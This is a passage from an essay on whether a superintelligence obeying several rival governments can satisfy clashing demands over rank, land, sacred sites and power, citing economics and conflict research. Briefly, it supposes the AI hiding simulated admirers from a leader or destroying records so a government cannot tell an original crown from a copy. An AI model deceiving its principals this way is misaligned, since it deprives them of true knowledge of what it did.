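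The evidence on proposers is more mixed. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined 31 studies in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* and found that stake size made almost no difference to what proposers offered in ultimatum games. Their analysis does not settle whether responders refuse less often when more is at stake, but it suggests that the offers in India may have shrunk partly because of the advice the proposers received.

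These experiments are only modest evidence about governments. A villager who refuses a fifth of a year's income loses more than two months' earnings, while a ruler who rejects a bad deal may lose nothing personally and leave millions of citizens to bear the loss. Refusal in the game also destroys the whole sum, whereas Belmere might resist and win a better share. The game ends after one offer, but if Belmere accepts 10% this year, Arvane may conclude that it would accept 5% next year. That gives Belmere a reason to refuse now, even if it loses a lot by doing so. In most of these experiments the players never meet, so a responder can take a tenth of the money without learning who got the rest, whereas Belmere would have to live beside a neighbour nine times as rich as itself.

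## What happens to goods valued for rank?

If Belmere accepts a tenth of a thousandfold expansion, it will be far richer. Its government may still hate the deal, because Belmere used to be Arvane's equal and would now be much poorer than Arvane. Further growth could make both states richer without changing which of them is ahead.

The economist Fred Hirsch made this problem famous in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). An economy can keep producing more food or steel, but it can't give every country a positional good such as the largest navy. Hirsch compared competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A university degree works partly like this, since each extra graduate makes the degree less useful for getting ahead of other applicants. Rank is the purest case, because in a ranking without ties no state can rise unless another falls.

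People who compete for rank can also waste a lot of money on it, as the economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985). Suppose Arvane, Belmere and Corland each spend 10% of their income trying to build the tallest tower on the river. If all three halved their spending, the towers would probably come out in the same order and each state would save 5% of its income. No government will cut back alone, because it would fall behind. A superintelligence that serves all three could draw up an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. The agreement would be a Pareto improvement, but all three governments asked for the tallest tower, and two of them still wouldn't have it.

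Whether the servant can obey every principal depends largely on whether they want to be ahead or only want not to be behind. If each of the three states ordered that neither neighbour be richer than it, the servant could obey them all by making the three equally rich. Growth would make this easier, since the servant could give new wealth to the poorer states until they caught up and take nothing from the richest. But if two states each ordered the servant to make them the richest, their orders would contradict each other, like the earlier orders for the most warships.

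### Wanting rank for what it brings

Parents sometimes outbid their neighbours for a house because the good local school admits only children who live nearby. They may only want a decent education for their children, rather than a better house than other people have. If a superintelligence gave every child an excellent teacher, these parents would have less reason to outbid anyone. People of high rank also tend to get better treatment from doctors, officials and employers, and a superintelligence that could offer everyone such treatment would weaken this motive for seeking rank.

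Governments can have similar motives. Corland may want the largest economy on the river because lenders charge large economies less and neighbours consult them before acting. The servant could arrange cheap credit for all three states, and the three could agree to consult one another. But the servant could not arrange for each state to be consulted first, because that benefit of rank is itself a kind of rank.

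The servant could find out which motive a principal has by asking whether the principal would still want to be first if everyone were treated equally well. Many people probably would. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews a large body of research and concludes that people seek status for its own sake. It reports that the desire appears across cultures and personalities, and that low status harms people's well-being and health. If this is right, treating everyone well would reduce the demand for rank but not end it.

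### How much do people care about rank?

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 academics, students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000; in the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000, with the same prices in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. When the choice was between two weeks of holiday while others had one, and four weeks while others had eight, far fewer chose the first option. Rank mattered most for attractiveness and for praise from a supervisor.

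Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found a similar pattern in a random sample of Swedes, who cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and car safety compared. The choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the respondents, so the exact proportions may not mean much. But the differences between goods suggest that a servant could more easily satisfy several principals who want safety and free time than several who want praise.

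Other experiments used real money. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people enjoy owning a thing more when somebody else wants it even more than they do and can't have it. In their basic model, a thing is worth this much to its owner:

v + α × (w − v)

Here v is what the owner would pay for the thing for its own sake, w is what the excluded person who wants it most would pay, and α measures how much the owner enjoys that person's unmet desire. If nobody excluded wants the thing more than the owner does, the second term is zero. Suppose Alice would pay $5 for a print for its own sake, Bob would pay $9, and α is 0.5. While Bob can't have one, the print is worth $5 + 0.5 × ($9 − $5) = $7 to Alice.

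In the first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight each wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. The experimenter then drew a random price, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy and $5 in groups where some could not.

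Imas's 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* describes this as roughly doubling what people would pay. That is right for the median in the T-shirt experiment, but a later experiment found a smaller effect. When 100 people bid online for an art print, the median offer rose from $4 to $6 if the computer was going to bar 40 of them at random.

A larger experiment tested whether it mattered how much the excluded people wanted the good. Imas and Madarász asked 446 people what they would pay for a print if the computer tossed one, two or three coins, each of which might bar another participant from buying. Among bidders who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average offer was $3.67 with one coin and 68 cents higher with three. About half of these bidders offered more as the likely number of excluded people grew, and a fifth offered less. Among bidders who knew that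 the others wanted the print no more than they did, the number of coins made no significant difference.

T-shirts and prints are very different from the ambitions of states, and the participants were strangers. But if the model is right, producing more can leave somebody worse off. Suppose the servant makes Bob a print of his own. Bob gains $9, but the value of Alice's print falls from $7 to $5, so this is not a Pareto improvement. If Bob paid her $3, both would come out ahead. In the model, the person who gets the new copy can always afford such a payment as long as α is no more than 1. Imas and Madarász estimate α at about 0.9 from the T-shirt experiment, although they put little weight on the figure. Alice might therefore be happy to sell her exclusivity. But if she ordered the servant to make sure that only she had a print, and she won't sell, the servant cannot obey both her and Bob.

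Exclusivity also reduces the gains from trading things that already exist. If there were only one print and Alice didn't care about Bob's envy, selling it to him would create $4 of value, because it would be worth $5 to her and he would pay $9. With α at 0.5, the print is worth $7 to her and the gain falls to $2. With α at 0.9, the gain is only 40 cents. A superintelligence looking for trades between principals who feel this way would find fewer worth making.

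### What stays scarce when goods are free?

If every household had a machine that made any object on request for free, an expensive watch would no longer reveal anything about its owner, because anyone could have the same one. Some economists and philosophers expect that people who care about status would then seek other people's time, which the machine cannot make. Someone who spends an hour stitching your shirt by hand cannot spend that hour on anyone else. This already happens to some extent. Machines made ordinary shirts cheap and handmade ones a luxury, and some shirtmakers now embroider initials on factory shirts to make them look handmade. The argument would fail if the machine could also copy people.

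Human attention is scarce in much the same way as rank. If each person can attend to only one other at a time, the total attention people receive equals the total they give. A superintelligence that did everybody's work would free many hours for conversation and performance, but it couldn't give everyone more attention than the average. Adding people wouldn't help either, since each new person would want attention as well as give it.

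Whether people will keep paying extra for human work depends on why they value it now. Many experiments have found that people like the same picture less when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that this holds even when people say they can't tell machine-made works from human ones. The usual explanations are that people value an artist's effort and a connection with the artist.

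Exclusivity seems to matter too. Imas and his colleague Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical art prints and varied how much AI they said was used to make them. Human-made work gained 44% in value when there was one copy instead of many, while AI-generated work gained 21%. Imas attributes this to people seeing anything an AI made as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. In 2026, though, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies made no difference for the AI prints. On either account, being the only copy added more value to the human-made work.

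The preference for human work may depend on comparing it with AI work. In one exercise that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made, but they thought more highly of the human label only when they saw it alongside AI art. The underlying study, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, also found that viewers gave the human artist more credit for art made with AI if they had first considered art that AI made alone. Research described by MIT Sloan found that people who knew the source favoured human work but showed no aversion to AI work. In a world full of machine-made things, the comparison would always be available, so the preference could last. People would also need to know which things were handmade, and a superintelligence could certify that honestly if none of its principals ordered it to lie.

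In the interview with Patel, Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, argued that human involvement is likely to stay scarce. A patient, for instance, might pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a doctor even if machines did everything else. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, was more doubtful. He said a Mongolian of the distant past, asked what automation would do, might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yoghurt and tents they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, machines kept producing new kinds of goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this to continue, though he said it could go either way. Imas agreed that if new machine-made goods appear quickly enough, people could end up spending almost nothing on human work as a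 share of their total spending.

Imas and Trammell were discussing where money will go, which is a poor measure of what people will quarrel over. People compete hard for gold medals, for example, though a medal costs very little to make. Arvane and Belmere may compete for the best human teachers and musicians if Imas is right, or to own the newest machine-made goods if Trammell is right. In Trammell's case, the superintelligence could deliver each new invention to both capitals on the same day. That would satisfy both governments if they only wanted the invention soon, but not if each wanted it before the other.

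### Can everyone be near the top of something?

A society can have more than one ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people judge themselves by how they differ from others. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who makes 15 out of 150 basketball shots, while his neighbours make one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, arrives. Nozick doubted that making people equal in one respect would end such comparisons, because they would start comparing themselves in another. He thought a society could reduce differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which abilities mattered most.

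A simple model gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose a large population has k rankings, and a person's place in one does not help predict their place in another. The chance that a person is below some percentile x in a single ranking is x, so the chance of being below it in all k is xᵏ. A person's best percentile therefore averages k/(k + 1), which is 50% with one ranking and 90% with nine. With nine rankings, then, a person's best one places them above nine in ten people on average.

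With three states, we can calculate the probability that every state leads at least one ranking, since percentiles aren't meaningful for so few. If there are k independent rankings with no ties, and each state is equally likely to lead each one, the probability is 1 − 3(2/3)ᵏ + 3(1/3)ᵏ.

| Independent rankings | Average person's best percentile | Chance that all three states lead in something |
|---|---|---|
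| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 62% |
| 9 | 90% | 92% |

A superintelligence could help Arvane become the best at mathematics, Belmere at music and Corland at sailing. If each government had ordered only that its country be the best at something, all three orders would be compatible.

The average person in each of the nine rankings is still at the 50th percentile, however, and somebody is still last. New rankings help only if people care more about their best result than their worst, and only if other people respect that result. The print experiment suggests that a prize nobody else wants may give its winner little pleasure. In practice, those who do well in one ranking also tend to do well in others. If Arvane's wealth buys it the best orchestras, universities and sailing teams, nine rankings may help little more than one.

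The economist Vlad Tarko is fairly optimistic about competition between rankings. In the model in his 2025 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, markets tend to break up the worst status contests into several competing hierarchies, and to replace the most damaging contests with more useful ones in which people compete for prestige. But Tarko adds that governments often try to prop up a single hierarchy, which is a concern here because Arvane, Belmere and Corland are governments. If Arvane leads the ranking that everyone respects most, it has good reason to order the superintelligence not to promote any others.

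### Can the loser live well enough not to mind?

Drexler proposes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that abundance could let some people stay far richer than others while everyone enjoys a high standard of living. Suppose Arvane wants to be nine times as rich as Belmere for the sake of rank itself, and Belmere only wants good hospitals and comfortable homes. Before the expansion, the servant might have been unable to satisfy both, because a tenth of the total would have left Belmere poor. After it, a tenth is enough to pay for what Belmere wants, so the servant can satisfy both.

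The solution works as long as no more than one principal insists on being first. Suppose each principal has a 50% chance of insisting, roughly the proportion who chose the higher rank in Solnick and Hemenway's question about income. The solution then works half the time with three principals, but only about 1% of the time with ten. The real odds may be lower, since people who rise to command a state probably care more about rank than most of the staff and students at a school of public health who answered the survey.

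The servant might try to satisfy the others with simulated company. It could surround Belmere's president with thousands of artificial courtiers who praised her speeches. If she only wanted to feel admired, this might work. The servant could then do the same for every other leader without anyone losing rank.

Simulated admirers would not satisfy a leader who wants the esteem of real people. If she orders a superintelligence to make the world's other leaders respect her, no number of simulated admirers can fulfill that order. Hiding the simulation from her would make her feel respected without carrying out the order. People already treat contests between humans as special even when machines are better. Computers have outplayed the best chess players for decades, yet people still follow the human world championship, and a player can't win that title by beating weak software.

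People may come to value artificial company more as it improves. Imas told Patel he considers this an open question, but gave an evolutionary reason to doubt it. People who insist on human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so later generations may inherit the preference. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Any such effect would also take many generations, and the three governments want their orders carried out now.

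The artificial admirers might also be conscious and sincere in their respect. Belmere's president could then have real esteem, but from minds the servant had created to admire her. Many people would find that less satisfying than winning over someone who was free to think badly of them.

### Why joint principals are a hard case

The title of Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* refers to the idea that people can choose whom they compare themselves with. Someone who would be an average lawyer in the capital may prefer to be the best lawyer in a small town. In a large population, a superintelligence could help people find or create thousands of these smaller groups, and many people might be quite happy in them.

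Joint principals have less freedom to do this. Arvane, Belmere and Corland share one river and one superintelligence, and they have to deal with each other every day. There are only three of them, so each can easily see who is ahead. Imas said in the interview that very rich people have often built up wealth partly to win the admiration of their peers. For a head of government who helps to command a superintelligence, the most obvious peers are the other principals. They may also all care about the same ranking, especially if the kind of rank they value most is command over others.

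The taste for exclusion will probably be a problem here too. Imas and Madarász found that excluding people mattered to bidders when those people wanted the good at least as much as the bidders did, and rival governments often want what the others have. The servant could look for honours that only one government cares about, but these would probably bring less prestige.

The principals are only part of the world, so they can all rise in rank if others fall. If each of the three states ordered a place among the world's three richest countries, the superintelligence could obey all of them, provided that no other country had a principal's right to object. Their combined gain in rank would equal the loss to the countries they overtook. All three might be pleased while they compared themselves mainly with those countries, but once they began to compare themselves mainly with one another, one of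 them would have to be third.

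## Can land and unique objects satisfy two claimants?

Arvane and Belmere both claim the valley between them. If each government orders the superintelligence to give it sole rule over the whole valley, the orders contradict each other, as would any two orders for sole possession of the same thing. But governments usually want land for some further reason, and the superintelligence may be able to give each of them what it wanted the land for.

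People have fought over territory more often than over almost anything else. In *Peace and War* (1991), the political scientist Kalevi Holsti classified the issues behind 177 wars and armed interventions between 1648 and 1989. Territory was the most common issue until the Second World War, after which more wars were about founding new states. John Vasquez reworked Holsti's figures to include closely related issues such as secession, and found that roughly four-fifths or more of the wars in each period involved territory. But many wars had several issues, and these counts don't show what each side wanted the land for.

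### Four reasons to want a valley

Arvane may want the valley for its copper. The superintelligence could mine copper elsewhere or invent a cheap material that does the same job. The valley's copper would then be worth less, so there would be less income to fight over. If Arvane's government depends on mining revenue, it will need another source of income, but that doesn't have to come from the valley.

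If Belmere is short of living space, the servant could build upwards, reclaim land from the sea, make a desert habitable or one day build settlements in space. These measures would satisfy an order for "homes for two million people" more easily than an order for "room for our towns to grow along the river", because many people would not accept a home in orbit in place of a house near their relatives.

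Either government may want the ridge above the valley for its security, since guns there could reach its towns. Egypt and Israel had a similar dispute over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel captured in 1967. Egypt wanted its land back, and Israel wanted Egyptian tanks kept far from its border. Under their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt recovered the whole peninsula and agreed to keep its army out of the part nearest Israel. A superintelligence could go further by designing defences that made the ridge useless to an attacker.

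That would also remove another reason to keep high ground. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as an example of territory that affects future bargaining power. A state that gives up such land becomes weaker and may then face new demands. If the ridge lost its military value, Belmere could give it up without that risk.

Finally, Arvane may want the valley because it crowned its first king there. A richer valley elsewhere would be no use, and the superintelligence may have nothing to offer in its place. The anthropologist Sosis observes in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that people have fought wars over deserts, swamps and other land with little material value. Such attachment does not have to be religious. Early Israeli kibbutz farmers were committed secularists, yet they described a mystical bond with the land.

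Sosis also says that most territorial disputes do not involve sacred land. If most claimants mainly want income, space or security, a superintelligence could probably satisfy many of them without moving a border. But one government can have all four motives at once. After the servant had provided the copper, the homes and the defences, Arvane might lose interest in the valley or still want it as much as ever.

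### What makes a place indivisible

In *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), the political scientist Ron Hassner explains why disputes over holy places are so hard to settle. He calls a place indivisible if its claimants believe that dividing it would destroy much of its value, that its boundaries are fixed, so nobody can shrink the claim or shift it slightly, and that nothing else is worth the same to them. Hassner thinks sacred sites meet all three conditions, unlike other land.

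The dispute at Ayodhya in India, one of Hassner's cases, fits this description well. Hindus and Muslims both claimed the site of a mosque that a Hindu crowd destroyed in 1992. An Indian court divided the ground three ways in 2010, and both sides appealed. In 2019 India's Supreme Court gave the whole site to the Hindu side and ordered the government to provide a larger plot elsewhere for a new mosque. Other land was easy to find, but both sides had gone to court for the original site.

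People do share some holy places, but Hassner argues in a later essay, *The Pessimist's Guide to Religious Cooperation*, that this happens only at small folk sites, "where it matters the least". He still thinks good management can reduce conflict at major ones. In the updated edition of *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) counts a 1967 arrangement in Jerusalem as a successful compromise. After capturing the Old City, Israel left an Islamic trust in charge of the compound that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif. Jews could visit but not pray there. The arrangement divided rights over the site but not the land itself. It was fragile, and clashes followed in 2000 when the parties failed to reach a settlement.

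A shrine may be harder to divide than a whole country. Sosis accepts that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible because their boundaries are clear. Sacred land is usually a much vaguer idea, and the land believers have in mind may bear little resemblance to the territory in dispute. They can therefore keep their idea of the land intact while their government gives up some of the territory. From 1972, successive Israeli governments declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed over Gaza's administration in 1993 and dismantled the Israeli settlements there in 2005. This is evidence that a government can give up land it has called inseparable, although the withdrawal did not bring peace.

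### Can an indivisible place become divisible again?

The political scientist Stacie Goddard has argued since 2006 that claimants make territory indivisible by the way they justify their claims. In her book on Jerusalem and Northern Ireland, Goddard (2009) attributes this to radical political rhetoric rather than ancient hatreds. Politicians choose arguments that will help them in bargaining, but those arguments can prevent them from compromising. If Arvane's president says that her country needs the valley's water, Belmere can accept that concern as reasonable and raise one of its own. If she says that God gave the valley to Arvane alone, she may win fervent supporters, but she can't then admit that Belmere has any claim without betraying them.

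If rhetoric made a place indivisible, different rhetoric might make it divisible again. Goddard's chapter *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (2010) describes a conflict that took almost a century to settle. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wanted that, and let people born there be British, Irish or both. It divided some of the things people had wanted sovereignty for, so nobody had to divide the territory.

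Monica Toft, another political scientist, doubts that socially made indivisibility is easier to deal with than the natural kind. Sosis's example of natural indivisibility is the biblical baby that King Solomon offered to cut in half for the two women who claimed it. Toft sees no good reason to think that a belief people have built up together is easy to undo, and Northern Ireland's long conflict supports her view.

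A superintelligence might shorten the process by suggesting justifications that the other side could accept. But Arvane could also order it to write the most stirring possible case for Arvane's sole right to the valley, Belmere could order the same for itself, and a fully obedient superintelligence would write both. Delay would also make things worse. The anthropologist Scott Atran, writing for the Library of Social Science (2018), says that issues with no religious meaning tend to become sacred during a long conflict.

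### One shrine and two claimants

Imagine a small shrine in the valley. Arvane believes it holds the grave of the country's founder, and Belmere believes its first prophet preached there. Suppose the shrine is worth 100 to each government, Arvane has a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and a war would destroy 30% of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 70 = 42 to Arvane and 0.4 × 70 = 28 to Belmere.

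They could instead draw lots with the same odds, which would be worth 60 to Arvane and 40 to Belmere. Powell uses this reasoning to argue that indivisibility cannot explain war by itself. Since fighting always involves some loss, there is always a lottery that both sides prefer to war, even if the prize can't be divided and both like taking risks. The odds don't have to match those of the war. In this example, both governments do better than by fighting if Arvane's chance in the draw is between 42% and 72%, so they could toss a coin.

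Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration. If two companies in a contract dispute have about the same chances of winning in arbitration as in a costly trial, they will prefer arbitration, but only if the loser cannot then go to court. He concludes that the real obstacle is a commitment problem. A superintelligence could run a draw that nobody could rig, but it also obeys the loser, who could order it to ignore the result.

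Another difficulty is that Powell's calculation assumes the claimants care who gets the shrine and what the dispute costs, but not how they settle it. Some people would find it honourable to lose a holy place in battle but shameful to gamble it away. Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told interviewers in 2009 that "our sacred duty is to fight", according to *What Sustains Wars*. To someone who thinks like this, a lottery could be worse than a war with the same odds. Other believers might welcome a lottery, since in the Bible Joshua casts lots to divide land among the tribes of Israel.

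If the two governments each controlled the shrine for half of every year, and half a year were worth half as much as a full year, each would get 50. But some believers feel that a rival's presence defiles a holy place. If sharing spoiled more than 16% of the shrine's value for Arvane, its half would be worth less than 42 and it would rather fight. Belmere, which is weaker, would accept a loss of up to 44%.

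Arvane could also keep the shrine and compensate Belmere. Any payment worth between 28 and 58 would leave both better off than fighting, if both were willing to put a price on the shrine. A superintelligence would help a great deal here, because it could produce something that Belmere valued highly at little cost to Arvane. Alternatively, it could build Belmere a replica of the shrine, identical down to the last scratch. The table compares the four arrangements for claimants with different motives.

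| What a government wants | Lottery | Turns | Arvane keeps the shrine and pays | Arvane keeps the shrine, Belmere gets a replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from visitors | Winner only | Both, half the year | Both | Both, if people visit the replica |
| A beautiful place to worship | Winner only | Both, half the year | Both, if Belmere builds a new shrine | Both |
| Contact with the original | Winner only | Both, half the year | Arvane only | Arvane only |
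| Sole possession of the original | Winner only | Neither | Arvane only | Arvane only |

Whether a replica can be holy depends on what makes the original holy. Sosis points out that sacred water has the same look, taste and chemistry as ordinary water. People make it sacred by what they do and say. If Belmere's priests could consecrate a new shrine as they bless new water, a replica might be fully sacred, and the servant could give both governments a holy place. But if the original is holy because the prophet once stood there, no ceremony will make that true of another building, even if a superintelligence copies every physical property of the stones.

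People often care about an object's history. The Acropolis Museum in Athens displays plaster casts of the Parthenon sculptures that are in London, and Greece still wants the originals. Better casts would probably not change that, since nobody objects to the current ones for being inaccurate.

Movable objects allow a stranger solution. If the two governments both claimed an ancient crown, the servant could make an exact copy, shuffle the two crowns, destroy every record of which was which, and give one to each government. Each would then have a 50% chance of owning the original, and neither would have to learn that it had lost. This might please people who mainly want to believe that they have the real crown, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants to know whether they do. The servant would also not have carried out both orders for the original, because one government would still have the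 copy.

### When an offer of money makes things worse

Compensation works only if the claimants are willing to trade, and some people are not. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues studied, which included land, Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade over such an issue, however much it would benefit their people. About four in five of the refugees, 54% of the students and 46% of the settlers met this definition.

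Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal and reported how they felt about it and whether they would support violence against it. One group of settlers, for example, read a deal in which Israel gave up 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. A second group read the same deal, except that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. A third version left out the payment, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. This concession was symbolic, because Israel would take in no refugees under any version of the deal.

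Settlers and students who were not absolutists were less angry and less willing to support violence when the deal included a material incentive, as an economist would expect. Adding incentives made absolutists, including absolutist refugees, angrier and more willing to support violence.

Offense at being offered money by an enemy does not explain all of the absolutists' bad reactions. The money came from Israel in the students' deals, but it came from the United States in the settlers' deal and from the United States and the European Union in the refugees'. Some of the incentives were also large. In one version of the settlers' deal, Israelis would live in peace and prosperity without any threat of war or terrorism, and absolutists still reacted badly.

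The study's deals were imaginary, and survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people would do. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach statistical significance. Earlier laboratory researchers had called such values "pseudosacred" because people often gave them up when offered enough in return. The researchers in this study couldn't offer anyone a real thousandfold increase in wealth, so some absolutists might eventually trade.

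Atran reports similar results from work with Ginges and Douglas Medin among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The effect also appeared for issues that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These results suggest that the finding is not limited to one conflict, but they come from the same group of researchers, so they do not independently confirm it.

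Results from the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations are more hopeful. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of both to compare 256 possible deals, and both groups valued 55 of them above the status quo. The favourites included practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, along with access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Material benefits can evidently appeal to a population as a whole even if they enrage its absolutists. But a deal that most people prefer may still fail if a minority is ready to fight it.

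For a shared superintelligence, the danger is mainly in using wealth to buy a sacred concession. If it made everyone in Belmere rich without asking for anything in return, there would be no bribe to resent, and the 2007 experiments don't suggest that the dispute over the shrine would get worse. But if Arvane then offered Belmere another trillion dollars for the shrine, the experiments suggest that the people who cared most might become more willing to fight for it.

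### Concessions that cost no land

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect to money. When the other side gave up something sacred of its own, the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students fell by about half, so a student with an even chance of reacting that way to the original deal would have had about a one-in-three chance with the concession. Among absolutist refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half, and intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell to roughly a quarter of its previous level. These results were less consistent than those for anger, since the average drop in settlers' support for violence was only borderline significant and the paper reports no such drop for students.

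These concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deals would work, so practical advantage probably does not explain the change. Political leaders spoke similarly. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told an interviewer that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, "and then we can talk" about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

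A superintelligence might be very good at finding such concessions. It could predict how people on both sides would react to each of countless possible apologies, ceremonies, names and forms of recognition. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on surveys and interviews with leaders to suggest ways for human negotiators to overcome these barriers, and a better mediator could presumably find more. A superintelligence might also learn which arguments persuade which people. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a study of Israelis, found only partial support for the idea that information about a conflict's losses helps to resolve it, and which arguments worked depended on the audience. For non-religious Israelis, a concrete future threat to democracy could change attitudes.

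But a symbolic concession can be hard to make even though it requires few material resources. Some settlers read about Palestinian recognition of a Jewish right to the land as a concession, while some students and refugees had to consider a very similar recognition as a sacrifice. Shallah said he would never accept the existence of Israel, and Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, has denied that a Palestinian nation exists. Either man might find it harder to recognize the other side's claim than to give up a great deal of money.

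The superintelligence could not make the concession on anyone's behalf. If Belmere wants Arvane to admit that it wronged Belmere's people, even a flawless apology might mean very little if the superintelligence wrote it and Arvane's president read it out under protest. A sincere apology would still leave the shrine under one country's control. Belmere may come to accept that and withdraw its claim, but the absolutists in the 2007 study only became less hostile to deals they still opposed.

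## Can several principals all have the power they want?

Whoever controls the shrine decides who may enter it. Governments often want land partly for this kind of power over people, and some want power for its own sake.

Sociologists have disagreed about whether one party's power must come at another's expense. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that a small circle of corporate, military and political leaders made the most important decisions in the United States. He defined the powerful as people who can get their way even if others resist, so any power they gain is a loss to whoever resists them. Talcott Parsons objected that Mills treated power as a fixed quantity to divide. In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Parsons compared power to money. When a bank lends out part of its customers' deposits, the borrowers have money to spend and the depositors still have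 money in their accounts, so the total amount of money has grown. Similarly, he thought, a government that people trust can make the whole society more powerful by carrying out projects that none of them could manage alone.

Another sociologist, Anthony Giddens, replied in 1968 that Parsons had almost lost sight of the fact that people exercise power over somebody. Mills and Parsons were largely describing different kinds of power. Power to achieve things can grow for everyone. A superintelligence might raise the number of hospitals that Arvane can build in a year from one to a thousand, and do the same for Belmere and Corland. Power over other people can't grow for everyone in this way. If Arvane can close Belmere's port whenever it likes, Belmere has lost the power to keep it open, and no technology can give both governments the final decision about the port.

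### Who gives the orders?

Command over the superintelligence involves both kinds of power. If the three states have equal votes on its joint orders, each holds a third of the total, and Arvane can get half only if the other two share the remaining half. But with a third of the votes, a state might achieve far more than it could with sole control of any government today.

A principal's share of the votes is an imperfect measure of its power. Suppose a simple majority decides, and Arvane, Belmere and Corland have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes. Any two of them can outvote the third, so Corland has as much influence as the others. If decisions must be unanimous, all three have a veto. The servant can obey all three if each orders that nothing happen to the river without its consent, but not if each orders that its own decision about the river be final.

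Each additional veto makes it harder to get anything done, because one more government can block a proposal. If each principal has an 80% chance of accepting a typical proposal, and they decide independently, three principals will all accept it about half the time and ten principals about 11% of the time. The principals could reduce this problem by letting each government command the servant alone within its own borders and voting only on matters that affect the others, such as the river.

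*AI 2027*, a fictional 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes one way to share command of an AI. In one of its two endings, an Oversight Committee of American technology executives and government officials, including the President, controls the country's most capable AI. The whole committee must approve any change to the AI's goals, and its formal orders outrank those of any individual leader. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. As an election approaches, the members support different candidates and agree to give both major parties the same access to the AI's advice. The AI can help both candidates write better speeches and policies, but only one candidate can win the presidency.

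### When a partner gains more

Suppose a new canal would bring Arvane 10 units of wealth and Belmere 16. If both governments care only about their own wealth, both will want it. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others. Today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy and could use its larger gain against them. He represented what a deal is worth to a state as

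V − k × (W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds the gap. If k is 1, the canal is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to Arvane, which accepts. If k is 2, the canal is worth −2, and Arvane refuses a project that would have made it richer. Belmere could solve the problem by paying Arvane 3, so that each gained 13. A superintelligence would be good at working out such payments, and they would satisfy a government that only wanted not to fall behind.

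Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this fear matters most between two states and weakens quickly as the number of states rises. To see why, take an extreme case in which each principal cares only about its lead, meaning its wealth minus the average wealth of the others. The table gives the change in Arvane's lead with two principals and with ten.

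| Deal | Two principals | Ten principals |
|---|---|---|
| Arvane and Belmere each gain 10 | 0 | +8.9 |
| Arvane gains 10, Belmere gains 16 | −6 | +8.2 |
| Every principal gains 10 | 0 | 0 |

With ten principals, Belmere's gain of 16 raises the average of Arvane's nine rivals by less than 2. Arvane would want the canal even if Belmere gained 80.

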